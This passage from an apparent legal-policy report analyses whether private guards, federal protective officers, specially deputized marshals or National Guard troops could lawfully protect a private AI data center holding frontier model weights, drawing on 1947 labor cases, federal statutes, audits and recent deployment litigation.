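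In *National Labor Relations Board v. E. C. Atkins & Co* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court described how this worked at an Indianapolis company that made saws, tools and armor plate. The company employed about six guards before it took on war work, and the War Department then required it to have 64. The guards signed agreements with the United States, wore armbands reading "Auxiliary Military Police" and could arrest anyone in the plants.

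The company and the Army divided control of the guards as follows:

| Matter | Company | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Money and equipment | Paid wages; supplied uniforms and weapons | Did not reimburse the wages |
| Hiring and dismissal | Recruited guards and could start dismissals | Could veto either |
| Command | Ran daily work through civilian chief guards | Directed drill and military duties; could take control in emergencies |
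| Discipline | Could dismiss guards, subject to the veto | Could court-martial them if no other punishment would work |

In practice, the Army supervised the guards lightly. The responsible officer was in Cincinnati and also oversaw guards at other plants. He gave the chief guards in Indianapolis only three orders, all general ones for the whole district, and they wrote every specific order themselves. The weekly drill was almost the only direct contact with the military, and it could not last more than an hour unless the plant's managers agreed. However, the Army could call the guards away to an emergency elsewhere, which might have left the plant short of protection when it most needed it.

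The case was a labor dispute in which the company refused to bargain with the union the guards had chosen, arguing that the guards were not its employees. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the company. It reasoned that the company still set the guards' wages, hours and promotions, and that the Army had taken only the control it needed for a limited military program.

The second case, *Labor Board v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp* (1947), was decided the same day and came from a Cleveland steelworks. The Court held 5–4 that militarized guards could choose a union that also represented the production workers. A lower court had feared that guards would be torn between the union and their duty to the government. The labor board answered that it had certified unions for more than 105 groups of such guards and knew of no case in which the war effort had suffered.

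Congress sided with the doubters five weeks later when it passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which still bars the board from certifying a union for guards if the union also admits other workers. The House had wanted to go further and deny plant guards the rights of employees, according to Jensen in the *Indiana Law Journal*, but the final law let them keep those rights. Private guards at a data center can therefore still form a union and strike, and a company that depends on them for armed protection needs a plan for that.

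### Whether the arrangement could return

Becoming a cleared contractor doesn't give a company's guards this status today. A president would have to revive the program, probably in a war or comparable emergency, and would need a legal basis for the arrest power. The 1947 decisions don't provide one, because the Court mentioned that power only in a footnote and didn't need to rule on it. The Army's power to court-martial the guards, its strongest disciplinary tool, would also be doubtful, because the Supreme Court sharply limited peacetime courts-martial of civilians in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) and several 1960 cases.

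Local police commissions outlasted the guards' military role. The Army released the Cleveland guards from that role in May 1944, but they kept the same duties and held city commissions as private policemen. Cleveland's regular police found it impractical to patrol such a large plant and had long left law enforcement there entirely to its guards. In Indianapolis, the company had kept only 11 guards by February 1946, and the city had sworn them in as deputy policemen.

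The Cleveland arrangement gave the company a great deal of control over guards with public powers. Their captain was also a deputy sheriff, yet he reported directly to the company's director of plant security in Pittsburgh and to the executive in charge of the works. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that guards could be public officers while they did police work and remain company employees in matters such as pay and hours. A similar commission would give the example site's guards more authority than a federal clearance would, because it would let them arrest intruders as police officers do. The site would have to be in a state that allows such commissions, and a local authority would have to be willing to grant them, but the site's operator wouldn't need a defense contract.

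## Can federal police guard a privately owned building?

Federal police guard some privately owned buildings, but only where a government agency rents space. The Federal Protective Service (FPS), a police force inside DHS, protects thousands of civilian federal workplaces, many of them in rented buildings. It has no clear authority over the example site, which has no federal tenant. If an agency moved in, FPS could protect the site, but most of the guards would probably be contractors without police powers.

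### What the statute covers

*Law enforcement authority of Secretary of Homeland Security* (40 U.S.C. § 1315) requires the secretary to protect property "owned, occupied, or secured" by the federal government, and the people on it. The next subsection, which lets the secretary appoint officers and gives them their powers, mentions only property "owned or occupied" by the government.

These officers may carry firearms. They may arrest without a warrant anyone who commits a federal offense in front of them or anyone they reasonably believe has committed a federal felony. Stealing trade secrets is a federal felony, so an officer on duty at a data center could arrest a suspected thief without having seen the theft. Like other police, the officer could not shoot someone just to save the drives holding the weights. The statute also requires officers to follow guidelines that the secretary and the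 attorney general approve.

It would be circular to argue that a private data center qualifies as "secured" by the government because DHS sent officers there. That reading would let the secretary bring any building in the country under federal protection. It would also leave the officers' powers without a source, since those depend on the narrower phrase. The duty to protect extends only to functions that Congress transferred to DHS in 2002. Before then, the force's guards policed federal buildings controlled by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's landlord.

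Another clause lets officers carry out other activities "for the promotion of homeland security" that the secretary prescribes. A determined secretary might cite it in an emergency to send officers to the example site. But Congress put the clause in a list of powers for officers who protect federal property, and reading it as a separate mission would make the limit to federally owned or occupied property almost pointless. DHS could not count on a court to accept its reading, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies on unclear statutes.

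### How far officers may go beyond the property line

Officers may work outside federal property "to the extent necessary" to protect it and the people on it. The Department of Homeland Security's *Protection of Federal Property* (2025), the proposed version of the service's new regulations, explains that an officer's action must be connected to an offense against that property or those people. For example, officers may act against someone who fires at a federal building from across the street.

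The 2025 regulations changed the charges officers can bring. Under the older GSA rules, someone who threw a brick while standing on GSA property could be cited for a minor offense, but if they stood one foot outside, prosecutors had to use the federal law against damaging government property or a state charge. The new regulations cover conduct in either place if it "affects, threatens, or endangers" federal property, with a penalty of up to 30 days in jail, a fine or both. The statute has allowed officers to work outside the property since 2002, so the regulations didn't extend the area where they may work.

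The Department of Homeland Security adopted the regulations in June 2025 after receiving no substantive comments. It later moved their start date up from January 1, 2026 to November 5, 2025. The department cited protests and violence at and near immigration facilities, according to AILA's *DHS Updates Effective Date for Final Rule on Protection of Federal Property* (2025), a notice from an association of immigration lawyers. In February 2026, the department amended the regulations, but only to remove obsolete cross-references (Department of Homeland Security, 2026).

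Federal officers have used their authority beyond the property line at protests. *Declaration of Robert Cantu* (Cantu, 2025), a sworn statement by the Federal Protective Service's deputy director for the Pacific Northwest, describes a crowd that attacked the Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) building in Portland, Oregon, on June 14, 2025. Federal officers pushed the protesters past the driveway and sidewalk into the middle of the street.

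At a data center under the service's protection, officers could likewise confront armed raiders on the access road before the raiders reached the fence. Officers would have a stronger legal basis for chasing raiders who escaped with drives if the government owned the drives, because the officers would then be recovering federal property. If the company owned them, the officers would have to rely on their power to arrest for federal felonies, and a defense lawyer could question whether they were still acting within their statutory duties.

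### Ways the example site might qualify

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conduct on Federal Property* (2025) defines a federal facility as a building that the government owns or leases "in whole or in part" and that federal employees or contractor workers regularly occupy for nonmilitary activities. Federal property also includes equipment and movable articles. Applied to a private data center, the statute and these definitions give the following results:

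| Arrangement | Support in the law | What officers could protect |
|---|---|---|
| An agency leases and uses the whole building | Clear | The building and its federal grounds |
| A contractor buys or rents a building solely for an agency's nonmilitary work | Clear in the regulations, less so in the statute | That building |
| An agency leases one suite | Clear for the suite, doubtful for the rest | The suite, and other areas as far as its safety requires |
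| An agency keeps its own servers in the data hall | Plausible for the servers, weak for the hall | The government's equipment |
| An agency buys computing time on the company's servers | None | Nothing |
| Federal staff work on site without a lease | Doubtful | Perhaps their office |
| The company signs an agreement with the secretary | None | Nothing |

A private owner can grant a lease of the first kind, as the Portland building's owner did. The government rents that building, and FPS officers guard it because ICE works there. In theory, an agency could lease the whole example site and hire the company to run it, which would make the company's technicians federal contractor workers. The agency would need a real use for the space and money for the rent, and it would have a hard time justifying a lease on a building whose machines mostly serve the company's own customers.

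Renting only a suite is cheaper, but the phrase "in whole or in part" could mean either that one rented office makes the entire building a federal facility or that only the rented part counts. The second reading fits the statute better, because an agency that rents a suite does not occupy the data hall next door. The regulations also support it, since their stated purpose is to protect federal buildings "or portions thereof". The difference might not matter in an armed raid, because gunfire in the data hall would endanger the federal staff down the corridor and officers could respond for that reason. They would not have that reason to respond if an employee quietly copied the company's weights in another wing.

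Server space raises a similar problem. If an agency owned a drive containing a copy of the weights, the drive could be federal property, and taking it without permission would violate the regulations. But the company's identical copy in the next rack would still be private. An agency that only buys computing time does not own or occupy anything in the building.

Federal staff could work at the site without a lease, for instance to test models before release. Their agency might then "occupy" an office in the ordinary sense, but the regulations' definition requires a building that the government owns or leases. Practice at nuclear power plants also suggests that having federal staff on site is not enough to bring federal police protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors at privately owned plants, and the owners must give them office space, but the plants' own security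 forces guard the sites.

The statute lets the secretary make agreements about law enforcement powers with federal agencies and with state and local governments, but only to protect property the federal government owns or occupies. The secretary may also lend officers to the head of an agency that controls such property. Neither provision allows a direct agreement with a private company. The service is funded entirely by fees from the agencies it protects, and the regulations have no provision for charging private customers.

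### The Defense Department's own property

A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 2672, lets the Pentagon appoint civilian or military personnel to protect property under its "jurisdiction, custody, or control". Their powers to carry firearms and make arrests are much like those of FPS officers. A data hall that the Pentagon leased and controlled for military work might qualify, but a company's own hall would not qualify just because the company had a defense contract. Civilian officers may also work outside the property to the extent needed to protect it, and guidelines approved by the attorney general may specify how far outside they can use their powers. This statute would suit a military tenant better than section 1315, because the FPS regulations cover buildings used for nonmilitary activities, but it does not help the example site while the site has no tenant.

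### Who would come

FPS has few officers for the number of buildings it protects. According to Cantu, it had 776 law enforcement officers in October 2025, including 497 inspectors, the officers who mainly patrol and answer calls. FPS protects about 8,000 facilities, or about 16 for each inspector. It plans its patrols around the working day, and its officers only occasionally answer emergencies at night or on weekends.

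A data center would need guards around the clock, because it runs all night and a raid would probably come when few people were there. Keeping five officers on site at all times would take at least 21 officers working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave or training. That is more than 4 percent of the country's inspectors for a single campus.

Cantu wrote in support of the government's case for sending the National Guard to Portland, so he had reason to stress the shortage of officers, and later evidence contradicted his count of those sent there. Even so, his account of June 14 suggests that reinforcements can be slow to arrive. Protesters began to advance on the building at about 4:30 p.m., and the officers barricaded themselves inside. A Border Patrol tactical unit reached them at about 6:12 p.m., more than an hour and a half later. A raid to steal drives would differ from a protest,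 but the thieves may need only minutes.

Most of the people at FPS posts are contract guards, whom the service calls protective security officers. In *Federal Protective Service* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted about 13,000 of them at roughly 2,500 facilities. They screen visitors, confront people who break building rules and report to FPS. They may seize illegal items and detain a visitor who refuses to remove a prohibited item, but FPS officers decide whether to issue a citation or make an arrest. Cantu stated that the guards have no law enforcement authority. If the example site came under federal protection and FPS staffed it in the usual way, the company could therefore replace its own contract guards with the government's and gain little arrest power at the fence.

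### How well the contract guards perform

In 2024, GAO's investigators tested these guards by trying to carry a bag with a prohibited item (a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife) into federal buildings. The guards found the item in 14 of 27 attempts. The tests covered 14 buildings in six of the service's 11 regions, and 11 of the buildings were in the higher-risk categories. GAO did not choose a representative sample of buildings, so the result can't be used as a national failure rate.

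The service's own tests support it, however. FPS recorded 529 covert tests in fiscal years 2020 through 2023. GAO discarded 41 because the records were inadequate or did not describe a real test. Guards missed the item in about half of the remaining 488. FPS usually listed the cause of a failure as "human factor", even where the written account pointed to a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a poor second search. This makes it hard to know what training the guards need. As of May 2026, GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open.

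These tests measured how well guards search bags, which matters at a data center mainly for keeping out weapons and devices. A data center has far fewer visitors than a Social Security office, so guards would have more time for each bag. The tests didn't measure how guards respond to an armed attack, and the limited evidence on that is more favorable. GAO credits contract guards with stopping a shooting at a federal building in Dallas in 2019, another at a Social Security office in 2021 and an armed attempt to break into the FBI's Cincinnati office in 2022.

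Reliable staffing may be a bigger concern. Between 2022 and GAO's report, guard shortages contributed to the full-day closure of 30 tax assistance centers and to 510 closures of Social Security offices. A data center can't close for the day when its guards fail to arrive. A separate audit by the DHS inspector general found that oversight of the guards was lacking (Government Executive, *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says*, 2024). The department objected that the audit focused on deficient visits to guard posts, which were less than 1 percent of the visits FPS made in that period.

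Replacing contract guards with sworn police would not necessarily improve the searches. The Department of Veterans Affairs has its own police force, but Government Executive (2026) reported in May that staff at all 30 of the department's locations in a GAO test failed to detect a multi-tool with a prohibited blade. Only two had metal detectors. One was not in use, and officers did nothing when the other's alarm went off. Hospitals are open to the public in a way that data centers are not, but officers at either must respond to alarms for their arrest powers to be of much use.

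### Police whom the company does not command

A committee decides on protective measures for a building that counts as a federal facility. It includes the federal tenants, the agency that owns or leases the space, and the organization responsible for security, but not a private landlord. The company could make requests, but FPS commanders would direct the officers and the secretary could send them elsewhere. When officers from other regions went to Portland in 2025, their usual buildings had to rely on the remaining officers or local police.

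The company might also find it harder to keep its own armed guards. The regulations ban firearms on federal property except where federal law allows them, so the company would have to show that its armed guards could lawfully stay. It would still need guards to look for stolen drives, because FPS inspections are for weapons and explosives. DHS acknowledges that officers may not use these inspections mainly to find evidence of crimes unrelated to federal property, so they could not routinely search bags for the company's own weights.

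Federal control brings more outside scrutiny than a private guard force usually gets. GAO and the inspector general can test the guards and publish the results, as they have done, and Congress can question the officials in charge. Neighbors can also sue the government. Residents of an apartment building across the street from the Portland ICE building sued in December 2025 to stop officers from using chemical agents that seeped into their homes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Reach Community Development v. US Department of Homeland Security*. A company that invited federal police onto its campus could face the same anger from its neighbors but couldn't order the officers to stop.

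## Can a company's guards be sworn in as deputy US marshals?

Special deputation means swearing in someone who is not a US marshal to exercise a deputy marshal's powers for a stated task and period. Thousands of guards employed by private security companies already have this status at federal courthouses. An attorney general could try to extend it to the example site's guards with a signature, but the legal basis would be weak because marshals exist to carry out federal functions and the site holds only private property.

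### The statute and the rule

Sections 561 to 566 of title 28 of the U.S. Code set out the powers and duties of the Marshals Service, and none of them expressly provides for special deputies. Section 561(f) lets the service's director appoint "such employees as are necessary" and designate them as law enforcement officers, according to the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal law. A guard who stays on a security company's payroll is hard to describe as one of those employees. Section 566 fits such a guard better because it requires the service to command all necessary assistance to carry out its duties. That power dates from 1789, when Congress let marshals call on citizens for help, as sheriffs did.

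A Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR 0.112, fills the gap. The January 2025 text on FindLaw lets the director deputize four groups:

- "Selected officers or employees of the Department of Justice"
- Federal, state or local police, "whenever the law enforcement needs of the U.S. Marshals Service so require"
- "Selected employees of private security companies in providing courtroom security for the Federal judiciary"
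- "Other persons designated by the Associate Attorney General"

Private guards appear only in the third group, which covers courtrooms. Guards at a data center would have to qualify as "other persons", and the rule doesn't say how to choose them. A lawyer could argue that the limit to courtrooms would be pointless if the department could deputize the same companies' employees anywhere under the next group. The opposing lawyer would answer that "other persons" has no such limit and that a senior official must designate them. The second reading fits the words better, but a regulation can't give the department more power than Congress did. CustomsMobile's *Subpart T—United States Marshals Service* lists four statutes as the rule's authority, which deal with running a department, delegating the attorney general's work and appointing special attorneys. None of them mentions private guards.

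In *Special Deputations of Private Citizens Providing Security to a Former Cabinet Member* (1983), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Marshals Service had improperly deputized four private bodyguards of a former cabinet member, "Mr. A". The four had been deputies since 1978, and Mr. A wanted the service to deputize three more employees and issue badges. Of the 637 special deputations then in force, only those four let private citizens guard a private person. The office found that the rule at the time didn't let the service's director deputize private citizens. The attorney general could, but only for a federal law enforcement function within the marshals' authority, and guarding Mr. A wasn't one.

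Today's rule removes the first objection but not the second. The 1983 lawyers also relied on a sentence in the statute that let the attorney general authorize marshals to appoint deputies. Congress dropped that sentence when it rewrote the law in 1988, so the attorney general's power may be weaker now. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and a later attorney general could ask for a new one.

### From application to expiry

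For the US Marshals Service to deputize a company's guards, a federal agency must sponsor them and show that they need to enforce federal law or carry concealed weapons. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Marshals Service's Special Deputation Authority* (2024), a small office in the service reviews most applications, and the deputy attorney general's office must also approve some types, including those for protecting people and those likely to cause controversy. A request for a private data center would surely be controversial.

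Applicants must be US citizens, complete a basic law enforcement course and have at least a year's experience at an agency with general arrest authority. They must also qualify with a firearm and have no domestic violence convictions. Many ordinary contract guards would fail the training and experience requirements, so the company would have to hire former police officers or ask for waivers.

A full deputation would give the example site's guards arrest power much like that of Federal Protective Service officers. They could also follow the thieves onto the public road as federal officers. However, the Marshals Service can limit a deputation to a place, a purpose or certain hours, and it may leave out arrest power.

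Deputizing the guards would hardly change the rules on when they can shoot. Deputies must accept the deadly force policy of the Justice Department or their own agency. The department's policy, as revised in 2022, doesn't allow officers to shoot solely to stop a suspect from escaping.

The rule requires every deputation to "expire on a date certain". The service's policy sets terms of one to three years for individuals, depending on the category. Group deputations for an event or emergency have no fixed maximum term, but the application form now limits them to the length of the operation. The service can end a deputation early, and sponsoring agencies must report when someone no longer needs the authority.

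### The guards at federal courthouses

The closest existing model for a data center is the court security officer, a contractor's armed guard who screens visitors, watches the building's perimeter and reinforces security at sensitive trials. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General counted 7,769 of them with special deputations between fiscal years 2020 and 2023. While on duty, they may carry concealed firearms and enforce federal law. Their contracts set eligibility requirements consistent with those for other special deputies, so they are generally better qualified than the example site's guards.

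The contractor employs and disciplines these officers, but the Marshals Service supervises their use of federal powers and can remove any of them for misconduct. They have also faced armed attackers. In January 2010, a man with a shotgun opened fire in the lobby of the Las Vegas federal courthouse, killing court security officer Stanley Cooper and wounding a deputy marshal. Other officers returned fire and killed the gunman.

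The paperwork has been much worse. The auditors examined the files of 31 court security officers and found that six had no proof of a valid deputation. They didn't choose the 31 at random, so the result isn't a national rate. But the service had also left expiry dates off these deputations, contrary to the rule. In April 2024 it began swearing the officers in again for five-year terms, and 91 of 93 districts had finished by September.

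The service also relied on contractors to investigate misconduct by their own employees, and the auditors found several significant cases that never reached its internal affairs office or the inspector general. A data center operator would have an even stronger reason to handle complaints quietly, because a scandal could end its guards' deputations.

### How well the Marshals Service controls its deputies

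In the same four years, the service approved 26,192 individual applications and 701 group applications, not counting the courthouse guards. Most requests were for state and local police joining federal task forces. Two officials and at most four contractors handled the applications, without formal training and with an unreliable database. They generally deferred to the sponsoring agency's account of why it needed the deputies.

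The auditors found approvals for employees of a local fire department who had no law enforcement authority, and for an intelligence agency that wasn't eligible to sponsor anyone. They had looked for risky applications, so these mistakes may not be typical. They also tested 33 task force deputations that seemed to have lapsed and confirmed that 27 had. Some officers with lapsed deputations had kept working on operations, at the risk of acting without authority.

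The most useful warning for AI companies comes from the Commerce Department, where the Marshals Service had deputized a security unit to protect the secretary and the department's "critical assets". The unit stretched that phrase to cover investigations of espionage, organized crime and money laundering. The service ended the deputations in 2021, after a Senate committee and the department had examined the unit. If guards at the example site were deputized to protect "critical AI assets", they might likewise decide that they could investigate employees or critics far from the campus. A safer deputation order would name the buildings and crimes it covers.

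The service and the department accepted all 11 of the inspector general's recommendations. They promised clearer rules on eligibility, better training for staff and an annual review of deputations.

### Elon Musk's bodyguards

Five months after the audit, CNN (2025) reported that the service had deputized members of Elon Musk's private security detail. Musk was advising President Trump and running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort. Four people confirmed the deputizations to CBS News, which reported that Musk had recently received several death threats. The progressive advocacy group Democracy Forward had to sue to get the service's records, according to its *Politicization of the U.S. Marshal Service*.

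Those records, in the U.S. Marshals Service's *Fourth Interim Response to Freedom of Information Act Request No. 2025-USMS-000897* (2026), show how fast the process can go. On February 6, 2025, a senior official at the service wrote to the deputy attorney general's office about deputizing Musk's guards. The next day he signed a memo citing "significant and credible threats" and recommending two-year deputations, valid only for protecting the head of DOGE. The memo didn't list anyone the service had consulted. By February 10 the deputy attorney general's office had approved the request, and the service was arranging to swear in guards in Austin, Texas, over the next two days. An internal email attributed the request to the White House.

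On February 13 the same official waived the usual requirements of a basic training course and a year of police experience for some of the guards, whose names the service has redacted. The service was still asking for certificates in protective work after the story broke on February 20, and it received them the following day.

The deputation's wording was also a problem. It covered protecting the head of DOGE, but in mid-February the White House said that Musk neither ran DOGE nor worked for it (Botros, 2025, *Elon Musk isn't in charge of DOGE or even an employee*). If a guard had used force, a lawyer could have argued that the deputation didn't cover protecting Musk.

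Democratic staff in the Senate asked what precedent there was for deputizing private security officers, whether it could lead to abuse, and who would be liable if something went wrong. One precedent in the news was the security detail for Anthony Fauci, the government's former infectious disease chief, but those guards came from a federal inspector general's office. In NBC News' *U.S. marshals waived training rules for Musk's armed DOGE security, emails show* (2026), Skye Perryman, the president of Democracy Forward, said the records showed the "lawlessness" with which Musk was allowed to operate. The Marshals Service said in 2025 that Musk's guards had authority only for personal protection, not for arrests. In April 2026, 11 months after Musk left the government, it could not immediately say whether the deputations had ended.

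The Musk case shows that the department will deputize private guards outside a courtroom, but not that it could lawfully do so for a private building. Musk was a temporary federal employee, and attacking a federal employee because of his official work is a federal crime. The government therefore had an interest in his safety that it lacked in Mr. A's. No court is known to have ruled on whether that interest was enough to make deputizing his guards lawful.

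### Whether the example site has a federal function

The 1983 opinion gives six factors for judging whether a federal function justifies a deputation. They are strongest for the courthouse guards and weakest for the example site:

| Factor | Courthouse guards | Musk's guards | Example site's guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals have legal authority for the task | Yes | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Marshals would normally do it | Yes | Sometimes, for officials | No |
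| An emergency or shortage prevents them | A permanent need for more guards | Threats, but other federal protection was possible | Only during a specific threat |
| Congress's wishes | It funds the program | No specific law | No specific law |
| The service can control the deputies | Yes, in buildings where marshals work | Difficult, as the guards travel with a private employer | Difficult without marshals on site |
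| Risk of liability for the service | Mostly confined to courthouses | Extends wherever Musk travels | High if there is an armed raid |

An attorney general who wanted to help the company would probably argue that stealing weights is a federal crime and that losing them to a foreign state would harm national security. The first argument is too broad, because bank robbery is also a federal crime and marshals don't guard banks. The second is more serious, especially since the president ordered agencies in June 2026 to guard frontier models. But a presidential order can't give the marshals a duty that Congress hasn't given them, and section 566 mainly concerns courts, prisoners, witnesses and fugitives. When Congress wanted armed private employees on airliners, it passed a law telling the government to deputize volunteer pilots.

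A specific plot against the site would strengthen the case for deputizing its guards. The Justice Department accepted in 1983 that a serious threat to break federal law might justify protecting a private person. If the FBI learned that a foreign team planned to raid the campus next month, the attorney general could reasonably treat defending it as federal law enforcement and deputize the guards for those weeks. Government property on the site would also help. In 1983, the department's lawyers did not object to the deputation of a few contractors' employees at military sites, because those guards were performing a federal function.

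A signature might be enough to start the arrangement even without such a threat, because nobody would have an obvious right to sue until a guard used the new powers. The first legal challenge might come from a suspect who argued in court that the guard who arrested him had no federal authority. The judge wouldn't have to accept the department's view of the statute, and a ruling against it could undermine every other arrest at the site.

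The next attorney general could cancel the deputations just as easily, or let them expire. The company would have no right to keep them, even if it had spent years recruiting former police officers for the purpose. A dispute with the White House could also end the deputations, even without a change of administration.

### The case for deputation and the case against

The main attraction of deputizing guards is speed, since Congress may take years to pass a law for AI sites, while the Musk request took about four days to approve. But that request came from the White House, and the service waived two of its main requirements. A company without such backing would wait longer. If its guards had to complete basic training first, the delay could be several months, and they would still need a year of police experience.

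Supporters can also argue that deputation needs no new law and that the Marshals Service can limit it closely to one site. This is a good argument for using it in a short emergency. If deputation became permanent, officials could decide the most contentious questions, including who pays and how closely the government must supervise the guards, and later change their answers in private. Lawsuits against deputized guards would also raise the question of who pays damages for their mistakes.

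The most serious objection is that the legal basis is thin. The department could answer it with a new Office of Legal Counsel opinion that treats frontier weights as a national security interest. Such an opinion would reassure officials more than judges, and the office would still have to explain why the marshals should have the job rather than the FBI or the military.

Favoritism is a danger because the rule doesn't say which "other persons" deserve deputation. An attorney general could deputize one developer's guards and refuse to deputize those of a competitor that had quarreled with the administration. Musk owned an AI developer, xAI, when the service deputized his guards, although it did so to protect him, not xAI's data centers. The department could reduce the risk of favoritism by publishing criteria and applying them to every company with comparable models. It could drop the criteria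 later, but a refusal that ignored them would be easier to criticize.

Weak supervision is easier to fix. The service could post a deputy marshal at the site to command the guards, use the courthouse contracts as a template, and require the company to report every complaint to the inspector general. The company would lose some control over its guards, and the service would need more staff. In 2024 its officials admitted to the auditors that they hadn't given special deputation enough resources because other police work came first.

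## Can the National Guard or the Army be posted at a private data center?

A governor can post National Guard members at a private data center in an emergency, as several governors did at nuclear power plants after September 11, 2001. A federal statute lets the Pentagon pay for it. The president would have a much weaker legal basis for sending the Army, or a state's Guard under federal command, unless the country faced a foreign attack. Neither force suits a permanent post, because guard duty takes soldiers away from military training and, in the Guard's case, from their civilian jobs.

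### Who commands the Guard, who pays and what it may do

The National Guard is a mostly part-time military force organized by state. Its members can serve in three ways:

| Form of service | Who commands | Who pays | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | What state law allows |
| Title 32 status | Governor | Federal government | What state law allows |
| Federal service (Title 10) | President | Federal government | Generally none, unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it |

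Title 32 status, named for the part of the U.S. Code that governs the Guard, suits a governor who wants soldiers at a data center but doesn't want the state to pay for them. The governor keeps command, so the president can't use this status to make an unwilling governor send troops.

Some states give Guard members on duty the powers of police officers, while others mainly expect them to support the police. State law also limits when a governor may call them out. In November 2025 a Tennessee judge ruled that Governor Bill Lee had probably exceeded his authority by sending the Guard to fight crime in Memphis, though the troops stayed while the state appealed. A governor who sent the Guard to the example site when there was no specific threat might face a similar lawsuit.

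### What the Posse Comitatus Act forbids

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the federal military to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes it. Congress passed the Act in 1878, after federal troops had policed the South during Reconstruction. It covers the Army, the other armed services under the Pentagon, and Guard members in federal service. It does not apply to Guard members whom a state has called to duty, as Jon Powers noted in an article on the Guard's work after September 11.

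The broadest exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against rebellion and some kinds of violent obstruction of the law. Congress has also let the military share equipment and information with police. It has let the military help the Justice Department in emergencies involving stolen nuclear material, but has made no similar exception for stolen model weights.

Presidents have long argued that soldiers who protect federal people and property are not executing the laws. Goldsmith (2025), in *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois*, writes that presidents have often used this "protective power" but that its basis in the Constitution and Supreme Court decisions is uncertain. It would do little to justify posting soldiers at the example site, which has no federal personnel or property. A government lawyer could argue that a model the Pentagon relies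 on serves a federal function, but that argument would stretch the power to cover many other private suppliers.

Soldiers guarding a data center could also easily cross from protecting it into enforcing the law. A soldier who stands in front of a door is protecting it, but one who handcuffs an intruder and searches his bag for drives is doing police work. In September 2025, federal judge Charles Breyer ruled that troops in Los Angeles had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up protective perimeters, blocking traffic and controlling crowds. An appeals court put the ruling on hold, but the ruling still shows that a court may not treat everything soldiers do around a building as protection.

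A foreign attack would change the legal position, because soldiers who fight off another country's commandos are defending the United States. President Roosevelt's December 1941 order authorizing military guards at strategic sites came during a declared war. But a sentry at a data center might not know whether the people cutting the fence work for a foreign state or a local gang.

Federal troops might also have wider authority to shoot than police do. The Pentagon's standing rules for using force inside the United States, which date from 2005, allow deadly force to prevent the theft or sabotage of assets that the president has designated as vital to national security, even if the military does not own them. If the president designated the weights, soldiers could have permission to shoot at thieves carrying off the drives that hold them. A court might still find a shooting unconstitutional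 if the thieves posed no serious danger to anyone, and lawyers would argue over whether a stolen model poses such a danger. Guard members under a governor's command follow their own state's rules on force, which may be no broader than those for police.

### The Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Illinois*

The president's power to take command of the Guard is narrower than it seemed in the summer of 2025. On October 4, 2025, President Trump called 300 members of the Illinois Guard into federal service to protect federal personnel and property after protests at an immigration facility near Chicago. He relied on 10 U.S.C. 12406(3), which lets the president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". A district court blocked the deployment, and on December 23 the Supreme Court refused, 6–3, to lift the block in *Trump v. Illinois*.

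The Court concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. The government had argued that it meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents. On the Court's reading, the president must have legal authority to enforce the law with the regular military but be unable to do so. The Posse Comitatus Act usually withholds that authority, and the government cited no exception. It relied instead on the protective power, while maintaining that protection does not count as executing the laws. The Court found it hard to see how the same work could count as executing the laws under section 12406(3).

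This reasoning makes section 12406(3) a poor basis for guarding a data center. If guarding a building is not law enforcement, the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't stop soldiers from doing it, but the president can't use section 12406(3) to call up the Guard for it. If it is law enforcement, the president needs an exception to the Act before using that section. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the Guard could apparently arrest immigrants but not do the protective work for which it is better suited.

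Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling. He gave the example of a mob about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the local police outnumbered and no regular troops near enough to help, and said that even then the president presumably couldn't use this statute to call up the Guard. He also warned that the order might lead presidents to use regular troops more often. A raid on a data center could be over long before the Guard or regular troops arrived, so the president would have to post them in advance, when it would be hardest to show that civilian police could not cope.

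The order is preliminary and does not affect other powers. Section 12406 also lets the president call up the Guard against an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of one. A foreign raid on the data center might support an argument about invasion, though the argument would be weak if the raiders were a dozen thieves. Goldsmith considers the Insurrection Act a stronger option for the president in general. It covers both the Guard and regular troops, and old precedents suggest that courts should defer to the president's judgment about when to use it. But its conditions concern rebellion and people obstructing the law or depriving others of their rights, and the risk of a future theft fits them badly.

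Goldsmith expected the order to end similar call-ups in California and Oregon, and on December 31 Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The order did not restrict deployments that a governor supports. Around the same time, 350 Guard members went to New Orleans after Louisiana's governor asked for federal funding.

### Federal money for guarding critical sites

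Congress created a funding program for state-commanded troops in 2004. Chapter 9 of the U.S. Code's *Title 32—National Guard*, which consists of sections 901 to 908, lets the secretary of defense pay a governor to use the Guard for a "homeland defense activity". The activity must meet several conditions:

- It must be "military protection" of the country's territory or people, or of "infrastructure or other assets of the United States".
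- If it protects infrastructure, the secretary must have determined that the infrastructure is critical to national security.
- It must guard against "a threat or aggression against the United States".
- The secretary must find it necessary and appropriate for the Guard to take part.

A private data center could probably qualify. The main textual obstacle is that "infrastructure of the United States" could mean property that the government owns. It more naturally means the nation's infrastructure, because the same sentence refers to the "domestic population of the United States", which plainly means the nation's people. The secretary doesn't have to wait for DHS to list the site, and a listing would not oblige the secretary to pay.

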